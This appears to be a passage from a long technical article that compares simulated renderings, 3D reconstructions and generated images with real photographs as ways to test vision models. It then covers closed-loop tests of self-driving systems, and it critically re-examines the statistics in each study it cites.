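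The photographs that looked ordinary are more informative. Inception-v3 had failed on all of them, but it correctly classified about 45% of their renderings, so Alcorn and colleagues conclude that their 3D objects are easier to recognise than the real ones. A tester who relied on these renderings would have missed nearly half of these failures. But Inception-v3 still failed on about 55% of the renderings, compared with only 17% of the ordinary views on a white background in their earlier check, so the renderings did reproduce something that made the photographs hard to classify. It may have been the pose or the background, since each rendering used the original photograph's background.

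They also filmed a mobile phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from strange angles. Inception-v3 recognised all four in normal poses but misclassified them in some frames of the videos. This fits the simulation's general prediction that unusual poses of familiar objects cause errors. Because the researchers selected the frames that failed, the videos can't show how often such errors happen or whether the simulation would have found failures at the same angles.

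### Comparing success rates instead of single images

A larger set of matched images comes from research on adversarial patches, which are printed patterns stuck on an object to make a model misread it. In *AdvScene* (May 2026), Yuan and Zhang reported how well a simulation predicts when such a patch will work. The main object was a road sign in three of their seven scenes, and a binder, a laptop, an envelope and a book in the other four. They reconstructed each scene in 3D from photographs and added the patch to the reconstruction. They also printed the same patch, stuck it on the real object and photographed it from many positions, with about 305 images per scene.

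For every photograph, the researchers estimated the camera's position and rendered the reconstruction from there, so they didn't have to arrange a real scene to match a rendering. They didn't select photographs by result, so the comparison includes views where the patch worked and views where it failed. The model was a vision transformer, and the patch counted as successful if the model gave the label the patch was designed to produce.

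They sorted the images into groups by distance and viewing angle and compared the success rates in each group. Their measure of consistency is

1 − |S_rendered − S_photographed|,

where S is the share of images in which the patch worked. As a baseline they used a common shortcut, which is to warp a flat picture of the patch to fit the view and paste it onto the image. This table gives the success rates in per cent:

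| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographs | Pasted patch | AdvScene rendering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6 | 50.0 | 58.6 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2 | 57.7 | 31.7 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7 | 44.5 | 63.7 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0 | 47.2 | 53.4 |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7 | 13.9 | 42.2 |
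| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2 | 8.3 | 34.8 |
| All images | | 45.3 | 51.7 | 46.0 |

Over all images, the consistency is 99.30% for AdvScene and 93.54% for the pasted patch. Both totals overstate consistency because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The pasted patch is wrong by 60 percentage points at close range and steep angles, where the real patch almost never worked. AdvScene's rendering overstates the patch's success by 17 points beyond three metres, which gives its worst group a consistency of 82.53%. Weighting every group equally gives averages of about 94% for AdvScene and 81% for the pasted patch, which seems a fairer summary.

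This kind of agreement is much weaker than the kind Leclerc's team measured in the studio. If a patch works in 45% of the photographs and 46% of the renderings, it could be succeeding in the same views or in almost entirely different ones. With AdvScene's overall rates, the share of images with the same result in both could be anywhere from 9% to 99%, and unrelated results would agree about half the time. The groups narrow this range when the success rate is near zero in both the photographs and the renderings, because nearly every image must then match, but the problem remains in groups with rates around 50%. Yuan and Zhang had paired images throughout, so they could have counted the pairs with the same result, which would have been more useful than the 99.30%.

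The rates are enough for some purposes, such as a city finding out how close a car must be before a doctored stop sign fools the car's camera. Single frames don't matter much there. The groups mix seven different objects, which may be why, between one and three metres, the real patch worked more often at steep angles than head-on. A table for each object would be easier to interpret.

Yuan and Zhang suspect that the rendering is less reliable at long range because the object covers fewer pixels, so small errors in the reconstruction or the camera position have more effect. They therefore focus on near and medium distances in the rest of their study. Other testers could do the same, using a few hundred photographs to find out where the simulation can be trusted and then running the large search only there.

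### Real tools and plastic ones

*Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?* (Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi, 2025) offers evidence on how much an object's material matters when no renderer is involved. The researchers photographed ten real tools and ten 3D-printed plastic objects on a table, using a camera on a robot arm pointed straight down. A program cut out each object from the photos, and eight open vision-language models described it in a few words. The researchers then compared these descriptions with ones written by people.

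All eight models did worse on the plastic objects than on the real tools when scored with CIDEr, which measures how well a caption matches the distinctive words in the human description. The average score fell from 1.43 to 0.60 for Qwen 2.5 VL, which did best on the real tools, and from 0.94 to 0.13 for BLIP-2. Mistral 3.1 described a black plastic wing nut as a chocolate with a light brown filling, and LLaVA 1.6 mistook a black plastic bolt for a firearm.

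Tavella and colleagues describe the two sets as geometrically similar, but most of the objects they list appear in only one set. Only the adjustable wrench, hammer and screwdriver are in both. The real set also has pliers, tweezers and a multimeter, while the printed set is mostly nuts and bolts. A loose nut seen from above, with nothing beside it to show its size, might be hard to identify even if it were made of steel. The colours also differ, since nearly all the printed objects are green or black.

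The results are also uncertain. Qwen's scores on the real tools have a standard deviation of 1.83, larger than their average, and with ten objects in each set, a gap as large as Qwen's would arise by chance roughly one time in five. Four of the eight models did better on the plastic objects when scored with ROUGE, another measure based on shared words, possibly in part because every human description of a printed object starts with "plastic" and a colour, which a model can get right without identifying the object.

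The study shows that these models make serious mistakes about real plastic objects photographed with a real camera, which is useful for robot builders to know. It can't show how much the material contributes to these mistakes. A better version would print two copies of each of the same ten tools, paint one to look like the original, and photograph all three versions in the same position. The painted copies would separate the effect of colour from the effect of how metal reflects light.

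### Why a photograph and its rendering can disagree

Material is one of four likely causes of a mismatch in a still image. Leclerc's team had to adjust the reflectance of their scanned objects by hand. A small error in reflectance hardly shows on a matt bowl, but a polished hammer head reflects the room, so the same error moves or removes the bright patches that make it look like metal.

Simulated lighting can be wrong even when the tester has measured the real lighting. An environment map records the light arriving at one point, and Blender treats that light as coming from infinitely far away, but real lamps are close. If a lamp hangs two metres from the mug and someone moves the mug half a metre towards it, the lamp's light on the mug becomes (2/1.5)² ≈ 1.8 times as strong, while in the rendering it stays the same. The studio scenes had objects in different places around the room, so this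 error may have affected some of the scenes.

Photographs and renderings are also processed differently. Phones usually merge several exposures, adjust the colours, remove noise and sharpen edges before they save a picture. In the example settings that Leclerc and colleagues published with their blog post, Blender takes only 16 samples of light per pixel, and a denoiser then smooths out the grain and possibly fine texture too. Shrinking a photograph to the 224 by 224 pixels that ResNet-18 works on removes much of the phone's sharpening, but differences in colour and contrast remain.

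The fourth cause is placement. An overlay helps a photographer match an object's outline, but a ball has the same outline whichever way it faces, and a mug with its handle hidden can turn a little without looking different. In tests by Alcorn and colleagues, a turn of eight to ten degrees could be enough to cause an error.

The effect of these differences depends on the decision margin. Suppose that together they shift the margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. If the model fails on a rendering with a margin of −0.2, it has a 42% chance of getting the photograph right. With a margin of −2, the chance is about 2%. A team that photographs its clearest failures will therefore report much better agreement than one that photographs failures at random. Leclerc's team don't describe how they chose the five successes and five failures for each object, so it is hard to say how well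 the 85% would hold for the rest of their renderings. Publishing each rendering's margin alongside the result on its photograph would largely solve this.

### A test that would separate the causes

The first step is to measure how often the model gives the same answer for two photographs of the same setup. The tester photographs a scene, takes it apart, rebuilds it from the same instructions and photographs it again. If the model's answers match in only 90% of these pairs, its answers on renders and photographs can't be expected to match much more often than that, and 85% agreement would be close to the limit.

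After that, the tester can correct one suspected cause at a time:

| Cause | Original version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | Render the pose that the tester planned | Measure the pose in the photograph and render that |
| Lighting | Use one environment map for the whole room | Record a new map at the spot where the object stands |
| Camera processing | Use the phone's finished picture | Use the raw sensor data from the same exposure, with fixed settings |
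| Material | Keep the object's own surface | Spray the real object matt grey and give the mesh the same grey |

Each cause has two versions, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and most of them cost only computer time. The tester needs to photograph each scene twice, once with the original object and once with the grey one. For every combination, the tester then calculates the average gap

G = (1/N) Σ |m_photo − m_rendering|,

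where m is the decision margin and the sum runs over all N scenes. The gap is better than counting matches because it uses every pair, including those where the answer doesn't change. The importance of lighting, for example, is the average drop in G when the tester switches from one map to a local one, taken over all eight settings of the other causes.

Trying every combination matters because the causes interact. Correcting the light may make a big difference for a shiny hammer but little for one sprayed grey. A tester who sprayed the hammer before correcting the light would conclude that lighting hardly matters, while one who corrected the light first would conclude that it matters a lot.

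Painting the hammer grey would also test whether metal caused the poor matches in the studio, because the painted hammer has the same shape but no longer shines. If it matched its rendering as well as the mug does, the metal was the problem. If it still matched badly, the more likely cause is its shape, which makes the match more sensitive to small errors in placement. Telling an agreement rate of 90% from one of 75% with reasonable certainty would take about 100 photographs of each kind of object, more than the studio test had.

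## Do scenes reconstructed from photographs or made by generative models give better tests?

Leclerc's team copied their studio into Blender by hand, but the metal tools matched their photographs less closely than the other objects did. A program can instead build the 3D copy from photographs of the real object. An image generator needs only a description, such as "a coffee mug on a beach", and no 3D scene. Either way, the tester doesn't have to find or model a mesh, but gives up some control over the scene.

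### How photographs become a scene

A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a neural network that stores one object or place. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, it returns a colour and a density, which is close to zero in empty air and high at a surface. To draw a pixel, the renderer follows a line from the camera through that pixel, queries the network at many points along the line and blends the colours:

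C = Σ T_i α_i c_i, where T_i = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − α_{i−1}).

Here c_i is the colour at point i, α_i is the opacity there, calculated from the density, and T_i is the share of light that gets past all the nearer points. If the line crosses a faint haze with an opacity of 0.1, then a blue mug with 0.8, then a wall with 0.9, their weights are 0.1, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.16, so the pixel is mostly blue.

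A program trains the network by adjusting it until the rendered pixels match photographs taken from known camera positions. The same rendering calculation then produces views from positions where nobody took a photograph.

3D Gaussian splatting replaces the network with many soft, coloured blobs. Each blob has a position, a shape, an opacity and a colour that can vary with the viewing direction. The renderer quickly projects the blobs onto the image and blends them from front to back in the same way. Yuan and Zhang used this method for the patched road signs and other objects that they compared with photographs. They added the patch to the scene partly as new blobs, and could then change the camera's position, direction and focal length.

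Changing the light or the material is much harder. In their standard form, both methods store the light that leaves each point without separating the surface's colour from the lamp's light, so a tester can't dim the lamp or give the mug a new glaze. The tester can move the camera around the mug, but can't realistically turn the mug under a fixed lamp, because its highlights and shadows would turn with it.

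The reconstruction is also reliable only near the photographed viewpoints. If every photograph shows a mug from above, the network has no information about the underside and may draw almost anything there. This is a particular problem when searching for failures, because the search may find views that the classifier gets wrong only because of errors in the reconstruction.

### Searching for a region of bad viewpoints

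Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, tried to avoid such false failures by searching for a whole region of bad viewpoints instead of a single one. A viewpoint v consists of six numbers, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position. The search looks for the distribution p of viewpoints that maximises

E_p[L(v)] + λH(p),

where L(v) is the classifier's loss on the image from viewpoint v, E_p is the average over the distribution, and H(p) is its entropy, which measures how spread out it is. The number λ sets how much the spread counts.

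Without the entropy term, the distribution would shrink towards the single worst viewpoint. A photographer would struggle to place a camera exactly there, and the failure might come from a flaw in the reconstruction. Such a flaw is less likely to fool the classifier across a wide range of viewpoints.

Dong and colleagues sampled viewpoints from a normal distribution, squeezed to fit the permitted range. In each of 100 rounds, the program rendered 50 viewpoints and moved the distribution towards those with higher losses, much as CMA-ES does. A NeRF can supply exact gradients, but computing them for one 400-by-400-pixel image would have taken more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

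They first tested the method on 100 meshes from BlenderKit, a website for 3D models, and trained a NeRF on 100 renderings of each. They could then compare the NeRF's image with one of the original mesh from the same viewpoint. The paper calls the second kind of image "real", but it is also a rendering. This table gives the failure rates when the camera could both move and rotate:

| Classifier | How they chose the viewpoints | Whole distribution, NeRF (%) | Centre only, NeRF (%) | Centre only, original mesh (%) |
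|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | At random | 54.0 | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | Search without entropy | 92.0 | 96 | 87 |
| ResNet-50 | Search with entropy | 88.8 | 98 | 91 |
| ViT-B/16 | At random | 47.5 | – | – |
| ViT-B/16 | Search without entropy | 85.0 | 91 | 77 |
| ViT-B/16 | Search with entropy | 82.1 | 92 | 88 |

From ordinary viewpoints, both classifiers failed on only about 20% of the images. The random rows show the average failure rate over the permitted range, not the worst viewpoint found by random search. When half of all viewpoints fail, 100 random views of an object will usually include a failure, so finding one doesn't require ViewFool. ViewFool also finds a region where more than 80% of viewpoints fail.

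The entropy term worked as intended. For ResNet-50, it increased the standard deviation of the camera's yaw from 4.6 to 21.6 degrees, while the failure rate within the region fell by only three percentage points. It also increased the share of failures that recurred with the original mesh, for both classifiers and whether the camera could move, rotate or do both. The gain was only one or two points when the camera could only move. Dong and colleagues ran each search once, so the smaller gains could be chance.

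### Seven of eight real objects

Dong and colleagues then photographed eight real objects on white paper with a mobile phone, using 100 photographs of each to train a NeRF. They searched for a viewpoint that would cause misclassification, filmed the real object from around that position, and ran ResNet-50 on 100 frames of the video. It misclassified every frame of a warplane, a school bus, a keyboard and a shoe, as well as 99% of the frames of a French loaf, 95% of a pineapple and 81% of a second warplane. It classified every frame of the orange correctly, perhaps because an orange looks much the same from every side.

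The frames of one video are nearly identical, so the result is closer to eight observations than 800. Dong and colleagues also report no videos from random viewpoints for comparison. If a random viewpoint had a 54% chance of producing a mostly misclassified video, as the first table might suggest, there would be about a 6% chance of at least seven of the eight objects failing without any search. The result shows that the failures occur with real objects, but it is weaker evidence that the search was needed to find them.

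The viewpoints they chose to fool ResNet-50 also fooled other classifiers, causing errors in 60% of Swin-B's images and 83% of EfficientNet-B0's. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports error rates at random viewpoints of 20% for Swin-B and 79% for EfficientNet-B0, though on a different set of objects. The bad viewpoints therefore seem to transfer to Swin-B, while EfficientNet-B0 might have failed about as often at random viewpoints.

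Dong and colleagues published 10,000 images from the bad viewpoints as a benchmark, ImageNet-V. Most of the 40 classifiers they tested scored between 70% and 80% on ordinary views of the same objects, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. The comparison is a little unfair to ResNet-50 because the search picked viewpoints that fooled it.

The method was slow. Each object took about 6.5 hours of training and 4.5 hours of searching on one graphics processor, or roughly three seconds for each viewpoint searched.

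### Does training on bad viewpoints help with new objects?

Ruan and colleagues used these searches to train classifiers. Their method, VIAT, alternates between finding bad viewpoints and teaching the network to handle them:

min_W Σ_i max_{p_i} {E[L_W(v)] + λH(p_i)},

where W stands for the network's weights and p_i is the distribution of viewpoints for object i. They combined 15 bell-shaped distributions per object, because a sofa might be hard to recognise both from above and from behind. They also used a faster version of NeRF and, after the first round, updated the viewpoints of only one object per class at a time.

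They rendered ten objects in each of 100 ImageNet classes, using nine per class for training and one for testing. The table shows how the training affected ResNet-50. The middle column is for a network trained on random viewpoints of the same objects.

| Test images | Standard (%) | Random viewpoints (%) | VIAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| New objects from bad viewpoints | 9.0 | 33.5 | 59.6 |
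| ImageNet-V | 28.2 | 32.8 | 39.0 |
| MIRO, objects from many directions | 57.4 | 58.8 | 65.9 |
| CO3D, everyday objects on video | 64.7 | 64.9 | 66.0 |
| ObjectNet photographs | 35.9 | 36.0 | 37.4 |

So the gain extends to unseen objects, at least in classes the network trained on. ViT-B/16 improved by a similar amount, from 29.1% to 83.1%. The gain on new objects was much smaller when Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on one object per class. Training on nine objects per class may explain much of the difference, although the networks and viewpoints also differed.

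Most of the improvement disappears outside these renderings. It was 51 points on the new objects but 11 on ImageNet-V, which also uses NeRFs, and less than two on CO3D and ObjectNet. One reason may be that people seldom photograph objects from such bad viewpoints, so there are few failures for the training to fix. The network may also have learned to recognise objects in this style of rendering. Testing it on photographs of the new objects from the bad viewpoints would distinguish these explanations.

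Ruan and colleagues also published ImageNet-V+, a set of 100,000 images from bad viewpoints. ViT-B/16 trained with VIAT scored 75.5% on it, while the best of the 40 other models scored 29.4%. But the benchmark has 1,000 objects in 100 classes, as does the set they used for VIAT. If the objects are the same, the network had already trained on nine out of ten of them, and the result is weak evidence of how well it recognizes new objects.

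*Omniview-Tuning* (2024) applies viewpoint training to models that link images and text. The training raised the accuracy of an open version of CLIP on ImageNet-V+ from 37.1% to 59.5% without reducing its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. It adjusted only 6.6 million of the model's 151 million parameters.

### Asking a generator for difficult pictures

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a text prompt. In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used one of these, Stable Diffusion, to make pictures of 113 kinds of object. Each prompt paired an object with one of 468 backgrounds, 47 textures or 32 materials, as in "a backpack in the wheat field". This gives 61,811 combinations, far more than would be practical to photograph or model by hand.

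These pictures were easy to classify. CLIP ViT-L/14 got about 94% to 96% of them right, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only images that four classifiers got wrong (three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50). After people checked them, 4,835 images remained. ResNet-101, which wasn't one of the four, scored 12.6% on these images and 67.7% on ImageNet.

That drop doesn't measure the effect of unusual backgrounds or materials, because the selection alone would lower the score. Zhang and colleagues ran a useful control by selecting ImageNet photographs in the same way:

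| Model | All ImageNet photographs (%) | Photographs selected as failures (%) | ImageNet-D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 11.1 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA | 79.3 | 41.4 | 49.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 65.2 | 72.0 |

The ImageNet-D paper concludes that failures found with generated images carry over to new models about as well as failures found with photographs. In the same results, all three models were less accurate on the selected photographs than on the generated images. ImageNet-D is a collection of difficult images, so its scores can't be used to estimate how often a background such as a wheat field causes an error.

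LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, two chatbots that accept images, had to choose between the correct label and the wrong label that CLIP ViT-L/14 preferred. LLaVA did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. LLaVA uses CLIP ViT-L/14 to process images, so it is a poor test of whether the failures carry over to an unrelated model.

Selecting failures also concentrates bad labels, which makes checking them especially important. As an invented example, suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 generated pictures don't show the requested object, and that all four classifiers are counted as failing on them. If all four also fail on 3% of the other 98,000, there are 2,940 real failures. About 40% of the selected pictures then have the wrong label, compared with 2% of all the generated pictures.

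Graduate students and then 679 paid workers checked the ImageNet-D images. The workers agreed on 91% of their answers. They also judged test images with known answers, so that the team could detect careless work. Workers accepted an image if they recognised the labelled object in it or thought the object shown could serve the same purpose. This rule is generous, because a mixing bowl could serve as a salad bowl without looking like one.

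### Changing one thing in a real photograph

Every ImageNet-D prompt produces a new picture, so a backpack in a wheat field and a backpack on a street are different backpacks. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) came closer to a counterfactual pair by editing real photographs. One model captioned the photograph, and a language model changed one part of the caption, such as the background or an adjective. Stable Diffusion then redrew the photograph to match the new caption, using a method meant to preserve everything else.

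The edited photographs covered 15 ImageNet classes that classifiers often recognise from their surroundings. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 79.9% on the original photographs to 74.0% on the edited ones, and CLIP's fell from 56.3% to 48.3%. In one example, ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies but missed the sled when the edit turned the huskies into schnauzers.

Redrawing a photograph could introduce errors even without an edit, so Prabhu and colleagues also passed the photographs through the generator with their original captions. Accuracy hardly changed, which makes it unlikely that redrawing alone caused the drop. This control doesn't cover accidental changes that come with an edit.

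To keep the labels correct, a program rejected captions in which the edit resembled the name of the labelled object. A hand check of 500 captions found that the program wrongly let through 1.6%. Another filter used CLIP to check that each picture had changed in the same way as its caption. Fifteen people then looked at 50 edited images and found the original label still plausible in 95% of them.

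An error rate of 5% in the labels matters because accuracy dropped by only 4 to 8 points. If ResNet-50 had been right on 80% of the photographs behind the mislabelled images, the wrong labels would account for about four of its six lost points. The sample is too small to settle this. Having people check every image, as Zhang and colleagues did, would have made the result much clearer.

Some edits also changed more of the image than the new caption called for. When Prabhu and colleagues replaced "woman" with "lifeguard" in a caption, the generator changed the person's apparent gender and made them muscular. In another picture, a typewriter became a stapler, which removed the space bar, the correct answer for that image. Edits like these can't show which change affected the classifier.

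### How precise are current image editors?

Bordes and colleagues describe a similar problem in *PUG*. They argue that generators can leave out parts of a prompt, so the tester can't be sure what a picture contains. They also warn that generators can reproduce images from their training data, which is a privacy risk. Reproduced images are also a problem for testers, because a classifier trained on the same web images may already have seen them.

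Editors have improved since then, but they still don't reliably change one property alone. *Beyond Plausibility* (2026) reports 621 colour changes to design assets by GPT-Image-2 and ten openly available editors. The open editors altered the right area in 73% to 98% of their outputs, but in 63% to 85% of those outputs no part of that area came close to the requested colour. GPT-Image-2 did best, but even when it produced the right colour, 12.5% of its images preserved the rest of the design poorly and 17.7% didn't confine the changes well to the target area. Some images had both faults, so between 17.7% and 30.2% had at least one.

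*Beyond Plausibility* tests editors on design assets, and an editor might do better or worse on a photograph of a mug in a kitchen. The paper also uses a strict definition of a correct colour. But a tester who changes the colour of a mesh in Blender can set an exact value without changing any other setting.

*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) introduces a test for this kind of precision. The test has 316 pairs of descriptions that differ in one attribute, such as colour, action or material, with questions about what should change and what should stay the same. A vision-language model answers the questions about what should stay the same. This is much cheaper than asking people, but the vision-language model may miss the same details as the models under test.

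The scoring rules in *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) list the changes an instruction allows and require everything else about the object to stay the same. An edit still gets four out of five if one feature that should stay the same changes so slightly that people notice only on close inspection. Such an edit is good enough for most designers, but the slight change could affect a classifier's decision when its margin is small.

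### Choosing a method

The strongest reply to Bordes and colleagues is that generative models cover far more content. Even the MAPS collection of Galella and colleagues has few of ImageNet's dog breeds, while a generative model can generate an image of a schnauzer pulling a sled without anyone building a 3D model of the dog.

| | Hand-made meshes | Scenes from photographs | Generated or edited images |
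|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Exact settings for object, camera, light, material and background | Exact camera settings; light and material usually fixed | Instructions in words; other properties may change too |
| Realism | Depends on the mesh, material and renderer | High near the photographed views, uncertain elsewhere | Often looks like a photograph, but may show impossible details |
| Coverage | Limited to objects that someone has modelled | Still objects and places that someone can photograph from many sides | Almost anything a short text can describe |
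| Label accuracy | High once a person has checked the mesh | High, because the photographer knows what the object is | Uncertain until a person checks each image |
| Cost | Finding and checking meshes, then about 1 to 15 seconds per image in the studies above | About 100 photographs and 11 hours of computing per object in ViewFool | Little modelling work, but a lot of checking |

The best choice depends on what the tester wants to find out. A reconstruction is probably best for measuring how a camera's position affects recognition of a particular factory machine, because it shows that machine in its real surroundings. Meshes are better for testing whether the factory's lighting causes errors. If nobody knows what might go wrong, the tester can use a generator to find many possible problems quickly.

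A tester can also use a generator to find a possible cause and meshes to confirm it. For the dog sled, the tester would buy or make one husky mesh and one schnauzer mesh, put each in front of the same sled with the same pose, harness, snow and light, and render the scene from many viewpoints. That test needs only two dog meshes, but to find the problem with meshes alone, someone would have had to think of schnauzers first.

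## What changes when the vision model steers a car or a robot?

When a vision model steers a car, its output moves the car and so changes what the camera records next. This is a closed loop. A test on a fixed set of images or a recorded video is an open loop, because the model's output doesn't affect the next image.

A closed loop repeats the same steps many times a second:

x_t = O(s_t), a_t = π(x_t), s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t).

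Here s_t is the state of the world at time t, including the position and speed of the car. O is the camera or renderer, which turns that state into an image x_t. The vision model and driving software make up π, which chooses an action a_t such as braking. T is the physics, which turns the state and the action into the next state.

A simulator can get O wrong, T wrong, or both. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), calls these errors the perception gap and the dynamics gap, respectively. If simulated tyres grip better than real ones, the real car may crash where the simulated one stopped, even though the vision model made no mistake either time.

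A model can also correct its earlier errors or make them worse. If it steers a little too far left, the next image shows the car left of centre, and a good model steers back. A model trained only on well-centred driving may misread that image and steer further left. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, cite earlier studies in which a model's average error on single images poorly predicted how well it drove.

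### When does a missed detection matter?

Suppose a car travels at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. It needs 14²/(2 × 7) = 14 metres to stop. Its detector checks ten images a second, and the car brakes as soon as the detector reports a pedestrian. The car stops in time if

d > vt + v²/2b,

where d is the distance at which the pedestrian comes into view, v is the speed, t is how long the detector misses the pedestrian, and b is the braking rate.

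On one drive, a pedestrian is standing in the road 40 metres ahead and the detector misses them in ten images, which span one second. The car travels 14 metres in that time, then brakes and stops 12 metres from the pedestrian. On another drive, a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 20 metres ahead and the detector misses them in only five images. The car travels 7 metres before it brakes, and it hits the pedestrian at about 13 km/h. With no missed images, it would have stopped 6 metres short.

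Counting missed images would rank the harmless drive as the worse one.

### Changing the weather in a copied video

*Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis* (Gaidon, Wang and colleagues, 2016) presented Virtual KITTI a year before CARLA appeared. The original KITTI is a set of videos and sensor data recorded from a car in Karlsruhe, Germany. The team rebuilt five of the videos in the game engine Unity, using the recorded positions of the camera and the other cars, and placed trees and buildings by hand. Each world took about one person-day to build.

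They then ran two trackers, programs that follow each car from frame to frame, on the real videos and the copies. Their main measure was

accuracy = 1 − (missed cars + false alarms + identity switches) / (cars to track),

with all the counts added up over the frames. One tracker averaged 81.7% on the real videos and 82.2% on the copies, and the other 85.9% and 86.0%.

The match is partly due to the method, because the team tuned the tracker's settings for each pair of videos to do well on both and to make the results as similar as possible. Even so, the first tracker followed 73.9% of cars for at least 80% of their time on screen in the real videos, compared with 63.9% in the copies. Gaidon and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to inconsistent hand labelling of half-hidden cars in the real videos.

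The researchers next changed the weather, the light and the camera's direction in the copies. Fog lowered the two trackers' accuracy by 45.2 and 57.4 percentage points, nearly all because they missed cars, while rain lowered it by 7.8 and 12.0 points. The researchers had no real videos of the same drives in fog or rain, so the close match in good weather doesn't confirm these numbers. The simulated rain also left out drops on the camera, so it might have been too easy for the trackers.

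*Virtual KITTI 2* (2020) updated the dataset and repeated the comparison. Changes in lighting had a smaller effect in the new version, so part of the earlier effect probably came from how the first version rendered light.

Both versions are recordings, so the camera car follows the same path whether or not the tracker misses the car ahead. Researchers now run closed-loop tests in interactive simulators such as CARLA, where the driving software controls the car.

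### From simulation to a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked closed-loop failures with a full-size car. They built a 3D copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian crosses the road and hesitates. The driving software was Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source system. The search varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they stopped.

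They ran 1,294 simulated tests and called a test unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. About 2% were unsafe. They then chose seven tests and repeated them on the real track with a pedestrian dummy:

| Result in simulation | Tests | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but with similar settings to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
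| Safe, with only safe tests nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the runs that the simulation predicted would be unsafe, 62.5% were unsafe, and of those it predicted would be safe, 93.3% were safe. With so few runs, the 95% intervals are wide, about 31% to 86% for the first figure and 70% to 99% for the second. The real uncertainty is larger, because runs of the same test resemble each other. But if the predictions were unrelated to the outcomes, there would be less than a 1% chance of finding at least five of the six unsafe runs among the eight predicted to be unsafe.

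Most of these failures came from planning or prediction rather than vision. Fremont and colleagues replayed the data from the six unsafe runs and attributed four to planning, because Apollo kept switching between giving way to the pedestrian and overtaking them. In another, Apollo detected the pedestrian but wrongly predicted that they would walk around the car. In the remaining run, the only collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Its detector used lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, so even that run is weak evidence about models that use cameras.

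In 3DB's studio experiment, the photographer could adjust the phone until the outlines matched, but a moving car is much harder to match. In five real runs of one test, the closest distance between the car and a pedestrian dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, perhaps partly because someone started the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown. Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the runs five times each, using the actual timings, but the real and simulated paths still differed at their worst points by about 5 to 11 metres or seconds. Repeated simulations differed from each other by about 1 to 4 on the same measure.

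The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't model a slight slope properly. The sharper turn changes the angle at which the camera views the pedestrian. If the detector then missed the pedestrian only in simulation or only in reality, a tester might blame the rendering when the cause was an error in the simulated physics.

Track tests are also slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs.

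### A model car and its simulated copy

A smaller car makes more runs practical. Stocco and colleagues used Donkey Car, a 1:16 scale self-driving model car that comes with a simulator. They drove it around an 11-metre track and built a copy in the simulator. They trained three lane-keeping networks twice, once on real images and once on simulated ones, and all six versions drove 50 laps without leaving the road.

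During later laps, a program altered the camera's images before they reached the network. It applied 19 effects, such as blur, noise and fog, at five strengths. In separate laps it added an adversarial pattern, designed to make the network steer the wrong way. The table shows how many laps the cars finished without leaving the road:

| Change to the images | Laps in each world | Finished in simulation | Finished on the real track |
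|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Weather effects | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast or saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Lower resolution or distortion | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| **All 19 effects** | **285** | **88** | **79** |
| Adversarial patterns | 36 | 4 | 14 |

The totals for the 19 effects are close, at 31% and 28%, but individual effects differed in both directions. Blur and changes of brightness, contrast or saturation stopped the real car more often than the simulated one, while lower resolution stopped it less often. The real car's failures were also worse. It did not get back onto the road in 191 of its 206 failed laps, compared with 152 of 197 in simulation.

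Adversarial patterns did more harm in simulation than on the real car. Stocco and colleagues suggest this is because clean, predictable simulated images are easier to attack. A tester who used only the simulator would overestimate the danger these patterns pose to this car.

Each network had one version trained on real images and another trained on simulated images, so some of these differences may come from the networks themselves. Running the version trained on real images in the simulator would help show which ones do. Motors and batteries also affect the results. The team recharged the real car whenever its battery fell below 11.8 volts, because lower voltages harmed its driving. Otherwise, a tester could easily mistake the effects of a low battery for those of blur.

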